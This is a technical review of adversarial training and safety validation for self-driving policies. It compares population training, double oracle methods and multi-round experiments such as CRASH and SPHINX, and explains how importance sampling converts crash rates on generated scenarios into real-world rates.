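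The guarantee also requires a zero-sum game. CAT does not quite meet this condition, because its attacker looks only for collisions. Vinitsky and colleagues cite Lloyd Shapley's 1964 result that repeated best responses can cycle in a variant of rock-paper-scissors that is not zero-sum.

In driving, the one successful version of Ma and colleagues' method used this kind of averaging, but it also restrained the adversary, so it is unclear how much the averaging contributed.

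### Training against a population

Another remedy is to train against several adversaries at once, which Vinitsky and colleagues did with simulated robots rather than cars. Each adversary is a network that adds its own commands to the robot's, at up to a quarter of the robot's maximum. At the start of every episode, the program picks one adversary at random, and only that adversary and the robot's policy learn from it. The adversaries start from different random weights, and the method does nothing else to make them differ. If the robot adapts too closely to one adversary, another can gain by attacking differently.

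To check whether the policies had adapted to particular adversaries, the researchers swapped adversaries between training runs. Policies trained against a single adversary earned high rewards against their own but did very badly against those from other runs. Policies trained against three adversaries still did well after the swap. However, these results are averages over each group of three adversaries, so they could mask an especially damaging one.

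The researchers also tested the robots without an adversary but with altered friction. The table shows the average reward, where higher is better.

| Robot | No adversary in training | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

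Training against a population of adversaries instead of a single one helped Hopper a great deal, Half-Cheetah somewhat and Ant hardly at all. Hopper's results improved up to three adversaries and then generally declined. The total amount of training was the same in every case, so each adversary in a larger population received less training, which may explain the decline. Varying friction and mass at random during training did slightly better than any population on Hopper and clearly better on Ant, but on Half-Cheetah it did much worse than ordinary training.

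Vinitsky and colleagues say they don't know why populations help. The group may approximate a random mix of attacks, or having several adversaries may make it more likely that one of them is strong. They also ask whether a single adversary would be enough if it could represent such a mix. The generators used for driving already come close to doing so. ADV-0 draws from a set of candidate paths that can include both a cut-in and a late merge, so it has less need for a population than an adversary limited to a bell curve. Separate generators could still help if each had learned to propose different kinds of path.

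### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives every past policy and attack equal weight, including early ones that turned out to be useless. The double oracle method instead keeps a list of policies and a list of attacks, and sets their weights by calculating the equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists. Each side then finds its best response to the opponent's equilibrium mix and adds it to its own list. The method stops when neither side can add anything that improves its result.

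In the braking game, the lists might start with a policy that brakes and an attacker that tailgates. The policy's best response to tailgating is to hold its speed, so that option is added to its list. In the equilibrium of the enlarged game, the policy always holds its speed. The attacker's best response is then to cut in, which is added to the attacker's list. The lists now contain every option, and solving the game gives the 5/9 mix. Neither side can improve on it, so the method stops after two additions.

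The double oracle method always reaches an equilibrium when the number of options is finite, although in the worst case it has to list every option first. Driving has infinitely many possible policies and attacks, so a version of the method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO) trains each new policy or attacker with reinforcement learning and estimates the crash rate of every pairing by simulation.

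This would be practical in a simple simulator. Ten policies and ten generators make 100 pairings. Testing each pairing on 100 scenes would take 10,000 episodes, about as many as a single training run of a million steps. Training the policies would take longer. On the two-GPU machine used for *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, a million steps took 4.0 hours with CAT and 5.9 hours with the full version of ADV-0, so training ten policies one after another would take roughly 40 to 60 hours. Camera-based planners would need far more computation because the simulator also has to render their images.

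The stopping rule is weaker in this version because reinforcement learning can miss an attack that exists. When the search adds nothing new, the policies may still have weaknesses that a better search would find.

### What ADV-0's convergence theorem requires

ADV-0 comes with a proof of convergence, Theorem 3.1. The theorem covers a regularised game, in which the attacker pays for moving away from ordinary traffic. The policy *π* tries to maximise the following quantity, and the generator *g* tries to minimise it:

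*J(π, g) + τ · KL(g ‖ g₀)*

As before, *J* is the expected return, *g₀* is the frozen original generator, and *τ* sets the price of moving away from it.

The proof works with a value function *V*, which gives the return that the policy can expect from each state *s* onwards. It defines an operation *T* that updates this estimate by looking one step ahead:

*(TV)(s) = max over a, min over g, of { R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] + τ · KL(g ‖ g₀) }*

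Here *a* is the policy's action, *R* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, and *γ* is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Applying *T* to two value functions reduces the largest difference between them to at most *γ* times its previous size. Applying *T* repeatedly therefore leads to the same value function from any starting point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error falls below 1% of its initial size after about 460 repetitions.

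This argument assumes a regularised objective for both players, exact inner optimisation and exact policy improvement. ADV-0's actual training departs from all three.

The objective must be regularised for both the policy and the attacker, so that the cost of departing from ordinary traffic counts in the value the policy maximises as well as in the attacker's objective. In ADV-0, only the attacker's objective includes this cost, and the policy maximises its ordinary driving reward. This is a deliberate design choice that neural networks don't require.

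**Exact inner optimisation** requires the attacker to find the ideal distribution over all possible paths for every state. A neural network trained on a limited number of preferences can only approximate this distribution. ADV-0 also chooses from a limited set of candidates. In tests with 32 candidates, it used its estimate of the returns to pick the most damaging one and was right 61% of the time. The operation *T* also lets the attacker choose again at every step, while ADV-0's attacker follows one path for the whole episode.

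**Exact policy improvement** requires the policy to take the best action in every state, given how the attacker will respond. Gradient updates move a network only part of the way toward that goal. They mostly improve it in situations it has recently met and can make it worse in others. ADV-0 also keeps the generator fixed while the policy trains, so the policy learns to handle the current attacks without accounting for how the attacker will respond.

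The braking game shows why that last difference matters. Suppose cut-ins and tailgating are equally common in ordinary traffic, and the temperature is 0.1 in units of crash probability. Against a policy that brakes, the ideal regularised attacker tailgates 98% of the time. A policy trained against this fixed attacker learns to hold its speed, and the attacker then cuts in 99% of the time. The cycle continues even though each side finds its exact best response and the attacker is penalised for departing from ordinary traffic. Smaller, more frequent updates on both sides can dampen these swings, but Theorem 3.1 does not cover them.

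The proof also requires a policy that can randomise. As written, the operation *T* has the policy pick a single action, and the attacker then responds to it. In the braking game, this leads the policy to always brake. That is not an equilibrium, because the attacker responds by tailgating, and holding speed would be better against a tailgater. A further argument in the paper's appendix allows the policy to choose actions at random, and an equilibrium then exists. A policy trained with TD3 is deterministic, so it does not meet this condition.

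Because the theorem's premises do not hold, it cannot guarantee that ADV-0 converges, although ADV-0 may still converge. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports a stability test in which none of five ADV-0 training runs diverged over two million steps. This is limited evidence of convergence, because none of the five CAT runs diverged either, and a policy that kept switching between two weaknesses might not count as diverging.

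ADV-0 provides a more relevant result by testing policies against both versions of its generator. Switching from the fixed generator to the retrained one lowered return by 4.9% for policies trained against the fixed version and by 2.5% for those trained against the retrained version. The latter policies are apparently harder to exploit with this kind of attack, but the comparison does not test them against attackers that learned independently. A test like the swaps of Vinitsky and colleagues would do so, by training several new generators from different starting points against each finished policy and measuring its worst result.

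## Measured effects of more rounds, more scenarios and more training

In the braking game, a policy retrained only on the latest attack keeps cycling, while one trained on the whole history of attacks slowly approaches an equilibrium. In *CRASH*, Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) tested both methods in a simulator. They ran five rounds and published the crash rate of every version of the policy against every attacker. They note that earlier projects using reinforcement learning typically stopped after one round of improvement.

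### Five rounds on a two-lane highway

The test scene contains only two cars, the ego vehicle and an attacker, on a two-lane highway in highway-env. The attacker starts in one of eight positions around the ego vehicle, such as directly behind or alongside it. Both cars learn by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the reward that will follow each available action, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate.

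The attacker earns a large reward for a collision and small rewards for approaching the ego vehicle. When Kulkarni and colleagues rewarded only collisions, the attacker quickly learned to speed up from behind and hit the ego vehicle, but it learned far more slowly once they used all eight starting positions. The method does not use a traffic prior to constrain the attacker. Fully trained attackers caused a crash in 97% of episodes against a rule-based driver and 90% against a learned one.

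In each round, a new attacker trains against frozen policies, and then the policy trains against frozen attackers. The team compared three ways of choosing the opponents:

- With latest-only training, each side meets only the other side's newest version.
- With a uniform pool, each side meets opponents drawn at random from all versions so far, much as in fictitious play.
- With a prioritised pool, each side meets strong opponents more often. The team measures strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and counts a crash as a win for the attacker and an episode without one as a win for the policy.

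Latest-only training looks very successful if each policy faces only the attacker it has just trained against.

| Round | Crash rate against the new attacker, before retraining | Crash rate against the same attacker, after retraining | Average crash rate against all five attackers, after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86% | 40% | 58% |
| 2 | 87% | 29% | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 32% | 59% |
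| 4 | 70% | 17% | 66% |
| 5 | 77% | 20% | 52% |

Retraining lowered the crash rate in every round, from an average of 77% to 28%, and later policies finished their rounds with lower crash rates than early ones. But the rate rose again to between 67% and 87% with each new attacker. Against all five attackers, the original policy crashed in 60% of episodes and the final policy in 52%, so most of the apparent progress was temporary.

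The policy lost much of what it had learned against the first attacker. That attacker made the original policy crash in 86% of episodes. The crash rate fell to 40% and then 32% over the next two rounds, but later rose to 66% and 83% before ending at 62%.

### What the pools changed

The next table gives the average crash rate against all five attackers for each way of choosing opponents.

| Rounds completed | Latest only | Uniform pool | Prioritised pool |
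| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 64% | 56% |
| 1 | 58% | 43% | 48% |
| 2 | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| 3 | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| 4 | 66% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 | 52% | 38% | 58% |

The uniform pool gave the only large lasting gain, cutting the crash rate from 64% to 38%. Kulkarni and colleagues describe this as a 26% reduction, but it is a fall of 26 percentage points, or 41% of the starting rate. The first round accounts for 21 of those points. The next four together added about five, while the rate rose or fell by 5 to 12 points from one round to the next. Each average covers 500 episodes and has a standard error of about two points, so the difference between the first and fifth rounds could be chance.

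The first round of uniform-pool training also helped against attackers created later. Against attackers two to five, the original policy crashed in 60% of episodes on average, compared with 46% after one round. By the fifth round, the policy had trained against every attacker in the test. Kulkarni and colleagues did not train a sixth attacker against it, so the 38% does not show how it would perform against a new one.

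The comparison between the columns is inexact because each way of choosing opponents produced its own five attackers. An attacker trained against a pool has to do reasonably well against every past policy, so it may exploit the newest one less than an attacker trained on that policy alone. The fourth uniform-pool policy crashed in 34% of episodes against its next attacker, compared with 77% at the same point in latest-only training. The policy may have been harder to attack, the attacker may have been weaker, or both. Testing the uniform-pool policies against the latest-only attackers would help distinguish these explanations.

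The uniform pool appears to have prevented most of the forgetting. Its final policy crashed in 31%, 43%, 28% and 50% of episodes against the first four attackers, while the final latest-only policy crashed in about 60% against each of its own first four. One policy can therefore handle several attackers moderately well. But it still crashed more often than the policies from the last two rounds of latest-only training, which crashed in 17% and 20% of episodes against the single attacker each had just trained on. The gap could come from a trade-off between defending against different attacks, too little training on each, or differences between the two sets of attackers.

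The prioritised pool made no lasting progress, and its final policy crashed in 92% of episodes against the second attacker. Concentrating on highly rated opponents may have left too little practice against the others. A single rating also can't show that an attacker is weak against most policies but very effective against one.

Some of the crashes were probably unavoidable. Kulkarni and colleagues did not check whether scenarios were solvable, and they counted crashes regardless of who caused them. They plan to reward the attacker only for failures in which the ego vehicle is clearly at fault. Without a solvability check, a plateau in the crash rate could mean that the policy has stopped learning, that it has reached the value of the game, or that the attacker keeps forcing crashes no driver could escape. They also do not report crash rates or speeds in ordinary traffic after retraining,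 or how much the results vary when the five rounds are repeated.

### One round at a T-intersection

An earlier experiment shows how much the results of a single round depend on the attacker's goal. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) trained two cars to cross a T-intersection in CARLA using small camera images. They then trained two versions of a third car as the attacker, each against only one of the two cars. The first version earned reward mainly for collisions. The second earned reward for driving off the road but not for hitting anything, and its strange behaviour confused the other cars. Finally, they retrained both cars against each version separately.

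Their collision rate is the proportion of error within each episode, averaged over 50 episodes, rather than the share of episodes with a crash. A car that hits something and stays there therefore scores worse than one that recovers.

| Attacker's goal | Car | Collision rate with cars, before retraining | After | Time to first collision, before retraining | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
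| Collide | 1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 60 s | 92 s |
| Collide | 2 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 28 s | 114 s |
| Leave the road | 1 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 14 s | 15 s |
| Leave the road | 2 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 15 s | 14 s |

Retraining against the off-road attacker cut the collision rate by more than four fifths for both cars, but retraining against the collision-seeking attacker raised it. Sharif and Marijan explain that the cars could rarely recover from deliberate collisions and so could not learn to avoid them, whereas the off-road attacker kept enough distance for the cars to avoid a collision. This fits the later argument for training on solvable scenarios.

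The times to the first collision complicate this explanation. Against the off-road attacker, the first collision came at about 15 seconds both before and after retraining. The cars seem to have learned mainly to keep driving after a collision, and Sharif and Marijan describe such recoveries. Against the collision-seeking attacker, retraining delayed the first collision considerably, even though the overall rate rose. A measure that recorded only whether a crash occurred could therefore have ranked the two attackers differently.

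Extra practice probably explains part of the improvement too. Retraining added about 45% to the cars' original training steps. Afterwards, both cars left their lane less often with an attacker present than they originally had without one. The first car's rate of lane errors was 0.09 before any attacker appeared and 0.04 after retraining against either attacker. The experiment had no control in which the cars trained for the same extra time without an attacker.

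Sharif and Marijan tested each retrained car only against the attacker it had trained with. They did not retrain the attacker against the improved cars and left that second round to future work.

### A loop with one published result

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a retraining cycle that a team could repeat any number of times. To find out why a policy fails, the program estimates, for each moment of a drive, which parts of the camera image influenced the policy, how many of those parts mattered for driving, how uncertain the policy's choice was, and how abruptly its commands changed. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then diagnoses the failure. A language model uses the diagnosis to plan a new scene meant to provoke the same failure, and the team retrains the policy on the original data and the new scenes.

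In one example, a car approaches in the wrong lane. The car is in view, but the original policy keeps the throttle slightly open and barely steers, then brakes fully when it is too late. The failure is diagnosed as hesitation, so the program generates scenes that require early braking. After retraining, the policy releases the throttle and brakes at about 40% of full strength while the other car is still approaching.

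The team tested four driving models and compared SPHINX's scenes with those from ChatScene and LLM-attacker. The success rate is the share of test scenes that a model completes without a collision or other infraction, so a model that stops does not score well.

| Driving model | Original | Retrained on ChatScene's scenes | Retrained on LLM-attacker's scenes | Retrained on SPHINX's scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
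| DAVE-2 | 22.1% | 41.9% | 57.5% | 85.7% |
| TransFuser | 31.0% | 49.8% | 65.3% | 88.3% |
| TCP | 37.1% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8% | 52.9% | 68.2% | 92.1% |

SPHINX cut the failure rate by 82–90%, far more than Zhang and colleagues or Mei and colleagues reduced the crash rate in MetaDrive. However, Do and colleagues do not report how many rounds this took or how the success rate changed between rounds. The result could come from one large round or many small ones, so it does not show when further rounds stop helping.

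The test scenes also favour SPHINX to some extent. The team pooled critical scenes from all three programs, so some came from SPHINX's own generator, and the paper does not report whether the test scenes were separate from the training scenes. This advantage alone is unlikely to explain the whole result. If each program supplied a third of the pool, a DAVE-2 policy that passed every SPHINX scene would still need to pass about 79% of the others to reach 85.7%. But the paper does not give the shares, and a larger share for SPHINX would weaken this argument.

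Two inconsistencies make the experiment harder to interpret. The set-up description lists a model called MILE, but the results list TCP instead. Do and colleagues also say that their filter excludes scenes with an unavoidable collision, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way into oncoming traffic, yet wrong-way drivers are one of the five categories in the test. The team may have kept only the wrong-way scenes in which a driver could avoid a collision, but the stated rule does not separate these from other wrong-way scenes.

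### More scenarios, or more recent ones

With more rounds, the policy trains on more scenarios, and the new scenarios target its current weaknesses. To separate these two effects, an experiment has to keep the amount of training constant and vary only the timing of the generator's learning.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* includes such a comparison for policies trained with TD3. In one version, the generator learns from preferences once, against the initial policy, and then stays fixed for a million training steps. In the full version of ADV-0, the generator keeps learning against the current policy. Both generators receive the same amount of training. The crash rates and route completion below are averages over five tests, four of which include attacks.

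| Training | Crash rate | Route completion | Crashes per 100 full routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded traffic only | 34.4% | 67.2% | 51 |
| Generator trained once, against the initial policy | 37.8% | 71.8% | 53 |
| Original generator, never retrained | 31.4% | 69.0% | 46 |
| Generator retrained throughout | 25.5% | 74.3% | 34 |

Training the generator only once, against the initial policy, gave worse results than leaving it unchanged, and the resulting policy crashed more often than one trained without attacks. This is likely because a policy's weaknesses change as it trains. A generator specialised on the initial policy keeps producing attacks that soon stop being informative, while the original generator at least produces a broad range of traffic.

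This is stronger evidence that up-to-date attacks help than CAT's fixed pool provided, because here the generator learned from the policy. But it comes from one algorithm, TD3, which gained far more from retraining the generator than the other five did. Even for TD3, the difference between 31.4% and 25.5% is only about two standard errors.

The same paper also compares performance on training and test scenes at different training budgets. The gap was smaller when the generator kept learning, which the paper takes as a sign that more varied attacks reduce overfitting to a limited set of scenes. The gap can also shrink because stronger attacks make the policy do worse on its training scenes, but ADV-0's better test results make that less of a concern here. The experiment does not establish how many scenes or updates are enough.

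Using more of the generated data did not always help. ADV-0 requires a minimum margin between the returns in a pair of attacks. At the margin the team used, 4.0 pairs were available on average and the policy's crash rate was 24.0%. Removing the margin increased the average to 7.6 pairs, but the crash rate was slightly higher, at 25.5%. A stricter margin left 2.5 pairs, and the crash rate was 24.4%. These differences are small, but they give no reason to prefer more pairs over more reliable ones.

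Retraining the generator also takes time. A million policy steps took 5.9 hours with retraining and 4.5 hours with a fixed generator, so the policy could train against the fixed generator for about 1.3 million steps in the same time. The paper compares the methods after equal numbers of steps, not equal hours. Part of the advantage could therefore disappear if training times were equal and the policy was still improving, as CAT's was near the end of its re-run for AlignADV.

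Longer training does not always help either. SparseDrive did best after two of five training passes, and ChatScene's policy eventually learned to stop the car. Teams therefore need to test versions saved during training rather than assume the last is best.

### Why later failures cost more to find

A search for failures becomes more expensive as it succeeds. Suppose that a share *p* of candidate scenarios makes the policy fail, and that the generator tries candidates independently until it finds one. The probability that the first failure comes on try *k* is *(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ p*, so the expected number of tries is

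*1·p + 2·(1 − p)p + 3·(1 − p)²p + … = 1/p*

If each round of retraining halves the share of failures, the expected number of tries doubles each time.

| Times halved | Share of candidates that cause a failure | Expected tries per failure | Expected tries for 400 failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 5% | 20 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 40 | 16,000 |
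| 5 | 1.25% | 80 | 32,000 |

Finding 400 failures after the fifth halving of the failure rate takes slightly more tries than the five earlier searches for 400 combined. At CAT's 3.34 seconds per scenario, generating the candidates would take just under an hour at first and about 30 hours after five halvings. At STRIVE's 153 seconds, the last search would take 57 days on one machine. For a camera-based planner that needs 1.4 GPU-hours of rendering per clip, finding a single failure would take 3.5 GPU-hours at first and 112 at the end. Seyam and colleagues avoided most of that rendering by searching with a copy of the planner that needs no images.

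Some searches also take much longer than the average. At a failure share of 1.25%, a search through 100 independent candidates finds no failures 28% of the time, and a team needs about 240 candidates for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A search may therefore find no failures only because it was too short.

Progress becomes harder to measure as failures become rarer. Estimating a failure rate with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes about 150 test episodes when the rate is 40%, and about 7,900 when it is 1.25%. A test with 100 scenes, as in most of the MetaDrive experiments, could not reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.5% to 1.25%.

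A better search can offset some of this. The ADV-0 experiments tested attacks against policies at four stages of training. Paths drawn at random from the current generator caused a crash in 31% of cases. Choosing the path with the lowest estimated return from 32 candidates raised this to 51%, and choosing only for collisions raised it to 57%. The expected number of full simulations per crash fell from 3.2 with random paths to about 2.0 with the first method and 1.8 with the second. The reduction is modest because crashes were already common. It could be much larger when failures are rare, but only if the estimate still distinguishes the few dangerous candidates from the rest.

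*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also gives direct evidence that the remaining weaknesses become rarer. As the policy improved, ADV-0's generator produced paths that are less likely in ordinary traffic. Retraining the generator can therefore keep the number of tries per failure low, but the failures increasingly involve unusual behaviour.

Do and colleagues expect a related problem for searches guided only by outcomes. A generator that is too weak causes few failures, so it has little to learn from. If the policy is too weak, almost every scenario causes a failure, and it is hard to tell good attacks from bad ones. They intend their diagnoses to guide the search in both cases by showing hesitation or misplaced attention even in a drive that ends safely. They do not report how many candidates SPHINX needs per failure, so it is unclear how much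 the diagnoses reduce the search.

Earlier versions of the policy can also guide the search for failures, since they fail more often and provide plenty of examples. AlignADV's success predictor learns from their runs. This helps only to the extent that the improved policy still fails in similar situations, and CRASH's results suggest that a policy's weaknesses can change with retraining. In latest-only training, the third attacker caused the second policy to crash in 67% of episodes but the original policy in only 36%. A search based on the original policy's failures might have missed that attack.

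## Why a crash rate on generated scenarios is not a crash rate on the road

The weaknesses that remain after several rounds of training increasingly involve behaviour that ordinary traffic rarely produces. Removing such a weakness prevents crashes on the road only as often as vehicles actually meet that behaviour. The real-world rate is a sum over kinds of encounter:

*R = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ*

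Here *fₖ* is the share of encounters that belong to kind *k*, and *pₖ* is the probability that the policy fails in one of them. Multiplying *R* by the number of encounters per mile gives failures per mile. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement* (2024) treats every possible scenario as its own kind, so the crash rate is the probability of a crash when scenarios occur as often as they do in natural traffic.

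An adversarial test may measure *pₖ* correctly, but the generator chooses the frequencies *fₖ*. The following made-up policy shows how much this matters.

| Kind of encounter | Number per million | Probability of failure | Expected failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 1 in a million | 1.00 |
| Conflict | 990 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 |
| Attack-like | 10 | 40% | 4.00 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 5.99 |

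Suppose adversarial training halves the failure rate in attack-like encounters, from 40% to 20%. The next table shows the expected failures per million encounters if attack-like encounters are as common as above, and if they are a hundred times rarer. The last column shows the results if training also doubles the failure rate in ordinary encounters, from one to two in a million.

| Attack-like encounters per million | Before training | Attack-like failures halved | Ordinary failures also doubled |
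| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.99 | 3.99 (−33%) | 4.99 (−17%) |
| 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.01 (−1%) | 3.01 (+48%) |

On a test made up of attacks, the crash rate is cut in half in all four cases. When the side effect is included, training reduces total failures only if there are more than about five attack-like encounters per million.

A small test in ordinary traffic would not detect the side effect either. In 100 scenes, the expected number of crashes would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The policies in the MetaDrive experiments crash in 10–20% of ordinary scenes, and adversarial training usually lowered that rate. Those results are weak evidence about a policy that already fails only once in a million ordinary encounters, because its remaining failures may have quite different causes. Rempe and colleagues' planner got worse on regular scenes when they tuned it on adversarial ones, so the side effect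 is possible.

How frequently each scenario occurs also depends on the policy. A car that keeps a longer gap gets into fewer conflicts with the car in front, but other drivers may cut into the gap more often. Retraining can therefore change both the frequency of a scenario and the chance of a crash in it.

### Weighting crashes by how common they are

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate a real rate from a test that deliberately contains too many dangerous cases. Each crash counts in proportion to how common its scenario is in real traffic compared with the test. If *P(x)* is the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *q(x)* is its probability in the test, the weight and the estimate from *n* tests are

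*W(x) = P(x) / q(x)*

*estimated rate = (sum of the weights of all crashes) / n*

In the earlier example with three possible paths, only two cause crashes. The cut-in, with a prior probability of 5%, always does, and the merge, with 10%, does 80% of the time. If the prior is right, the true crash rate in this scene is 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.8, or 13%. At a temperature of 0.1, ADV-0 picks the cut-in 80% of the time and the merge 20%, which gives a raw crash rate of 96%. Each cut-in crash has a weight of 0.05/0.80, or about 0.06, and each merge crash has a weight of about 0.5. The weighted crash rate is 13%, which matches the true rate.

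CAT always generates the merge, so its raw crash rate is 80%. Multiplying by the weight of 0.10 gives an estimate of 8%. This omits the five percentage points from the cut-in, which CAT never generates. Weighting therefore requires that the test has some chance of producing every scenario in which the policy could crash, and a generator that repeats one successful type of scenario does not meet this requirement. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes one way to meet it, by finding the most likely scenario in each separate region of danger and then sampling around all of them.

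The other requirement is that *P(x)* is known, because any error in it carries over into the weighted estimate. If cut-ins were ten times rarer than the prior implies, the true crash rate would be 8.5%, but the weighted estimate would still be 13%.

Even when both conditions hold, the estimate can be useless. Suppose a team tests the made-up policy from the first table in 10,000 encounters of each kind. It should expect about 4,000 crashes in attack-like encounters, 10 in conflicts and 0.01 in ordinary traffic. In 99 tests out of 100, no crash occurs in ordinary traffic, and the estimate is about 5.0 failures per million instead of 5.99. In the remaining test, a single crash in ordinary traffic raises the estimate to about 105 per million. The estimates average to the correct rate over many tests, but each one is either too low or far too high.

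None of the retraining experiments described so far weighted its crashes this way. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* uses the term "importance sampling", but for choosing harmful paths to train on, not for converting the resulting crashes into a crash rate on the road.

### A test that keeps the weights

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, built a simulated test around these weights. The other vehicles drive as the team's model of natural traffic says they would, except that selected vehicles at selected moments make an adversarial move with a learned probability. Because the program knows both probabilities at every step, it can calculate the weight of the whole episode as a product of ratios:

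*W = [P(u₀ | s₀) / q(u₀ | s₀)] × [P(u₁ | s₁) / q(u₁ | s₁)] × …*

Here *s* is the traffic situation at each step and *u* is what the other vehicles do. At steps without an adversarial choice, the ratio is 1. Limiting the number of adversarial steps matters because small changes multiply. If every ratio were 1.1 or 0.9 at random, two episodes' weights would commonly differ by a factor of 50 after 400 steps, or 40 seconds at ten steps a second.

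The generator's reward is zero for an episode without a crash and negative for one with a crash, and the penalty grows with the weight. It therefore learns to produce crashes at least as often as real traffic would justify. The ideal generator would produce only crashes, each in proportion to its frequency on the road. CAT's scores are close to this ideal, but CAT always picks the highest-scoring path, whereas an unbiased test would draw paths in proportion to their scores.

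The generator learns nothing about crashes from most moments in traffic, so Feng and colleagues delete those moments from the training data and join the critical ones together. On a two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

Their first test vehicle, a simulated one, crashed in 0.321% of 400-metre drives among the adversarial traffic, compared with 0.0000158% in natural traffic. The raw rate was therefore about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, it agreed with the natural rate to within the precision of the test. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 drives on average instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. This reduction is smaller than the rise in crashes because the weights are unequal, so the weighted test needed more crashes to reach the same precision. By these figures, it needed about 290, compared with about 30 for the natural test.

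The check on the weighted estimate is fairly rough, because the team's 234 million simulated drives in natural traffic contain only about 37 crashes at that rate. A count of 37 has a 90% margin of error of about 27%, and the margins are wider for each type of crash.

A generator that causes more crashes can be worse for measuring how often a vehicle crashes. In one failed variant, the generator learned only from episodes it had produced itself. Its raw crash rate climbed during training, but the weighted estimate fell below the true rate, probably because the generator concentrated on crashes it could already cause and stopped sampling the rest. Feng and colleagues fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging policy.

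The same environment gave an accurate rate for a second driving model, without further training. A team could therefore in principle test a policy before and after adversarial training and compare the two weighted rates. Feng and colleagues tested vehicles without retraining them, and left training on their near-misses to future work.

They also drove a real car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 drives on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculate that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each. Although the car was real, the frequencies still come from a traffic model. The model covers moving vehicles and the shape of the road, but not other conditions such as the weather.

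### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the main obstacle to safe self-driving is that so little of the available data contains information about dangerous events, a problem that grows as vehicles become safer. They note that in perception, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data can usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one.

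Liu and Feng express the problem as a theorem about gradients, which determine how a network's weights change during training. Suppose only a share *b* of the data is safety-critical, and the rest contributes nothing to the gradient on average. Under a further independence assumption, a gradient estimate from all the data has at least 1/*b* times the variance of one that sets the ordinary data's contribution to zero. If one sample in a million is safety-critical, the variance is at least a million times larger. They call this growth exponential because they define rarity as a logarithm, but halving the share of critical data only doubles the minimum factor.

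The condition that ordinary data contributes nothing fits training an attacker, the example Liu and Feng give, much better than it fits training a driver. In the made-up example with 0.1 attack-like encounters per million, ordinary encounters account for half of all failures, and a policy that trains only on dangerous moments gets no practice with ordinary ones.

Importance sampling does not remove the curse in complicated traffic. Liu and Feng cite evidence that it can become very inefficient there because the weights vary so much, and they say many methods therefore handle only short scenes with few moving vehicles. They also warn that errors in simulated behaviour can make a vehicle look safer or more dangerous than it is.

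Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe one such error in *Simulating the Unseen*. Simulators usually vary physical conditions independently, so combinations such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility do not occur realistically or at a controllable rate. Three independent conditions that each had a probability of 1% would coincide once in a million drives, but if rain causes all three, they might coincide once in a few hundred. Weighting cannot correct this, because *P(x)* itself is wrong. Li and colleagues add that developers tend to report the total distance simulated, which does not show whether the simulation covered such combinations.

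Near-misses are more common than crashes, which makes them convenient to measure. Li and colleagues consider measures such as time to collision reliable for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk, because many encounters with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely.

### What ADV-0's bound assumes about real traffic

Besides testing its policies on recorded dangerous scenes, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* offers a theoretical link to real driving. Theorem 3.2 gives a lower limit on a policy's return in the real world:

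*J(π, real) ≥ J(π, g) − [√2 · γ / (1 − γ)] · Vmax · √KL(g ‖ g₀)*

*Vmax* is the highest return possible from any state, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the convergence theorem. The original generator *g₀* serves as the traffic prior. A policy that does well against the attacks should therefore do well on the road, minus a penalty for how far the attacks depart from the prior.

**Real traffic must match the prior.** The penalty measures how far the attacks are from the prior, not from real traffic. The proof in the appendix assumes that the prior is a "high-fidelity approximation of the real-world dynamics" and then substitutes the prior for real traffic. The appendix later calls a version of this "a strong assumption" and limits the guarantee to events that are plausible under the prior.

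Without the assumption, the bound needs another penalty, equal to *2γ/(1 − γ)* times *Vmax* times the total variation distance between real traffic and the prior. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra penalty exceeds *Vmax* once the distance is above about 0.005. Even a much smaller distance would not show how common the rare events are. Traffic with 10 attack-like encounters per million and traffic with 0.1 per million are only 0.00001 apart by this measure, yet in the example the same training cut failures by 17% in one and raised them by 48% in the other.

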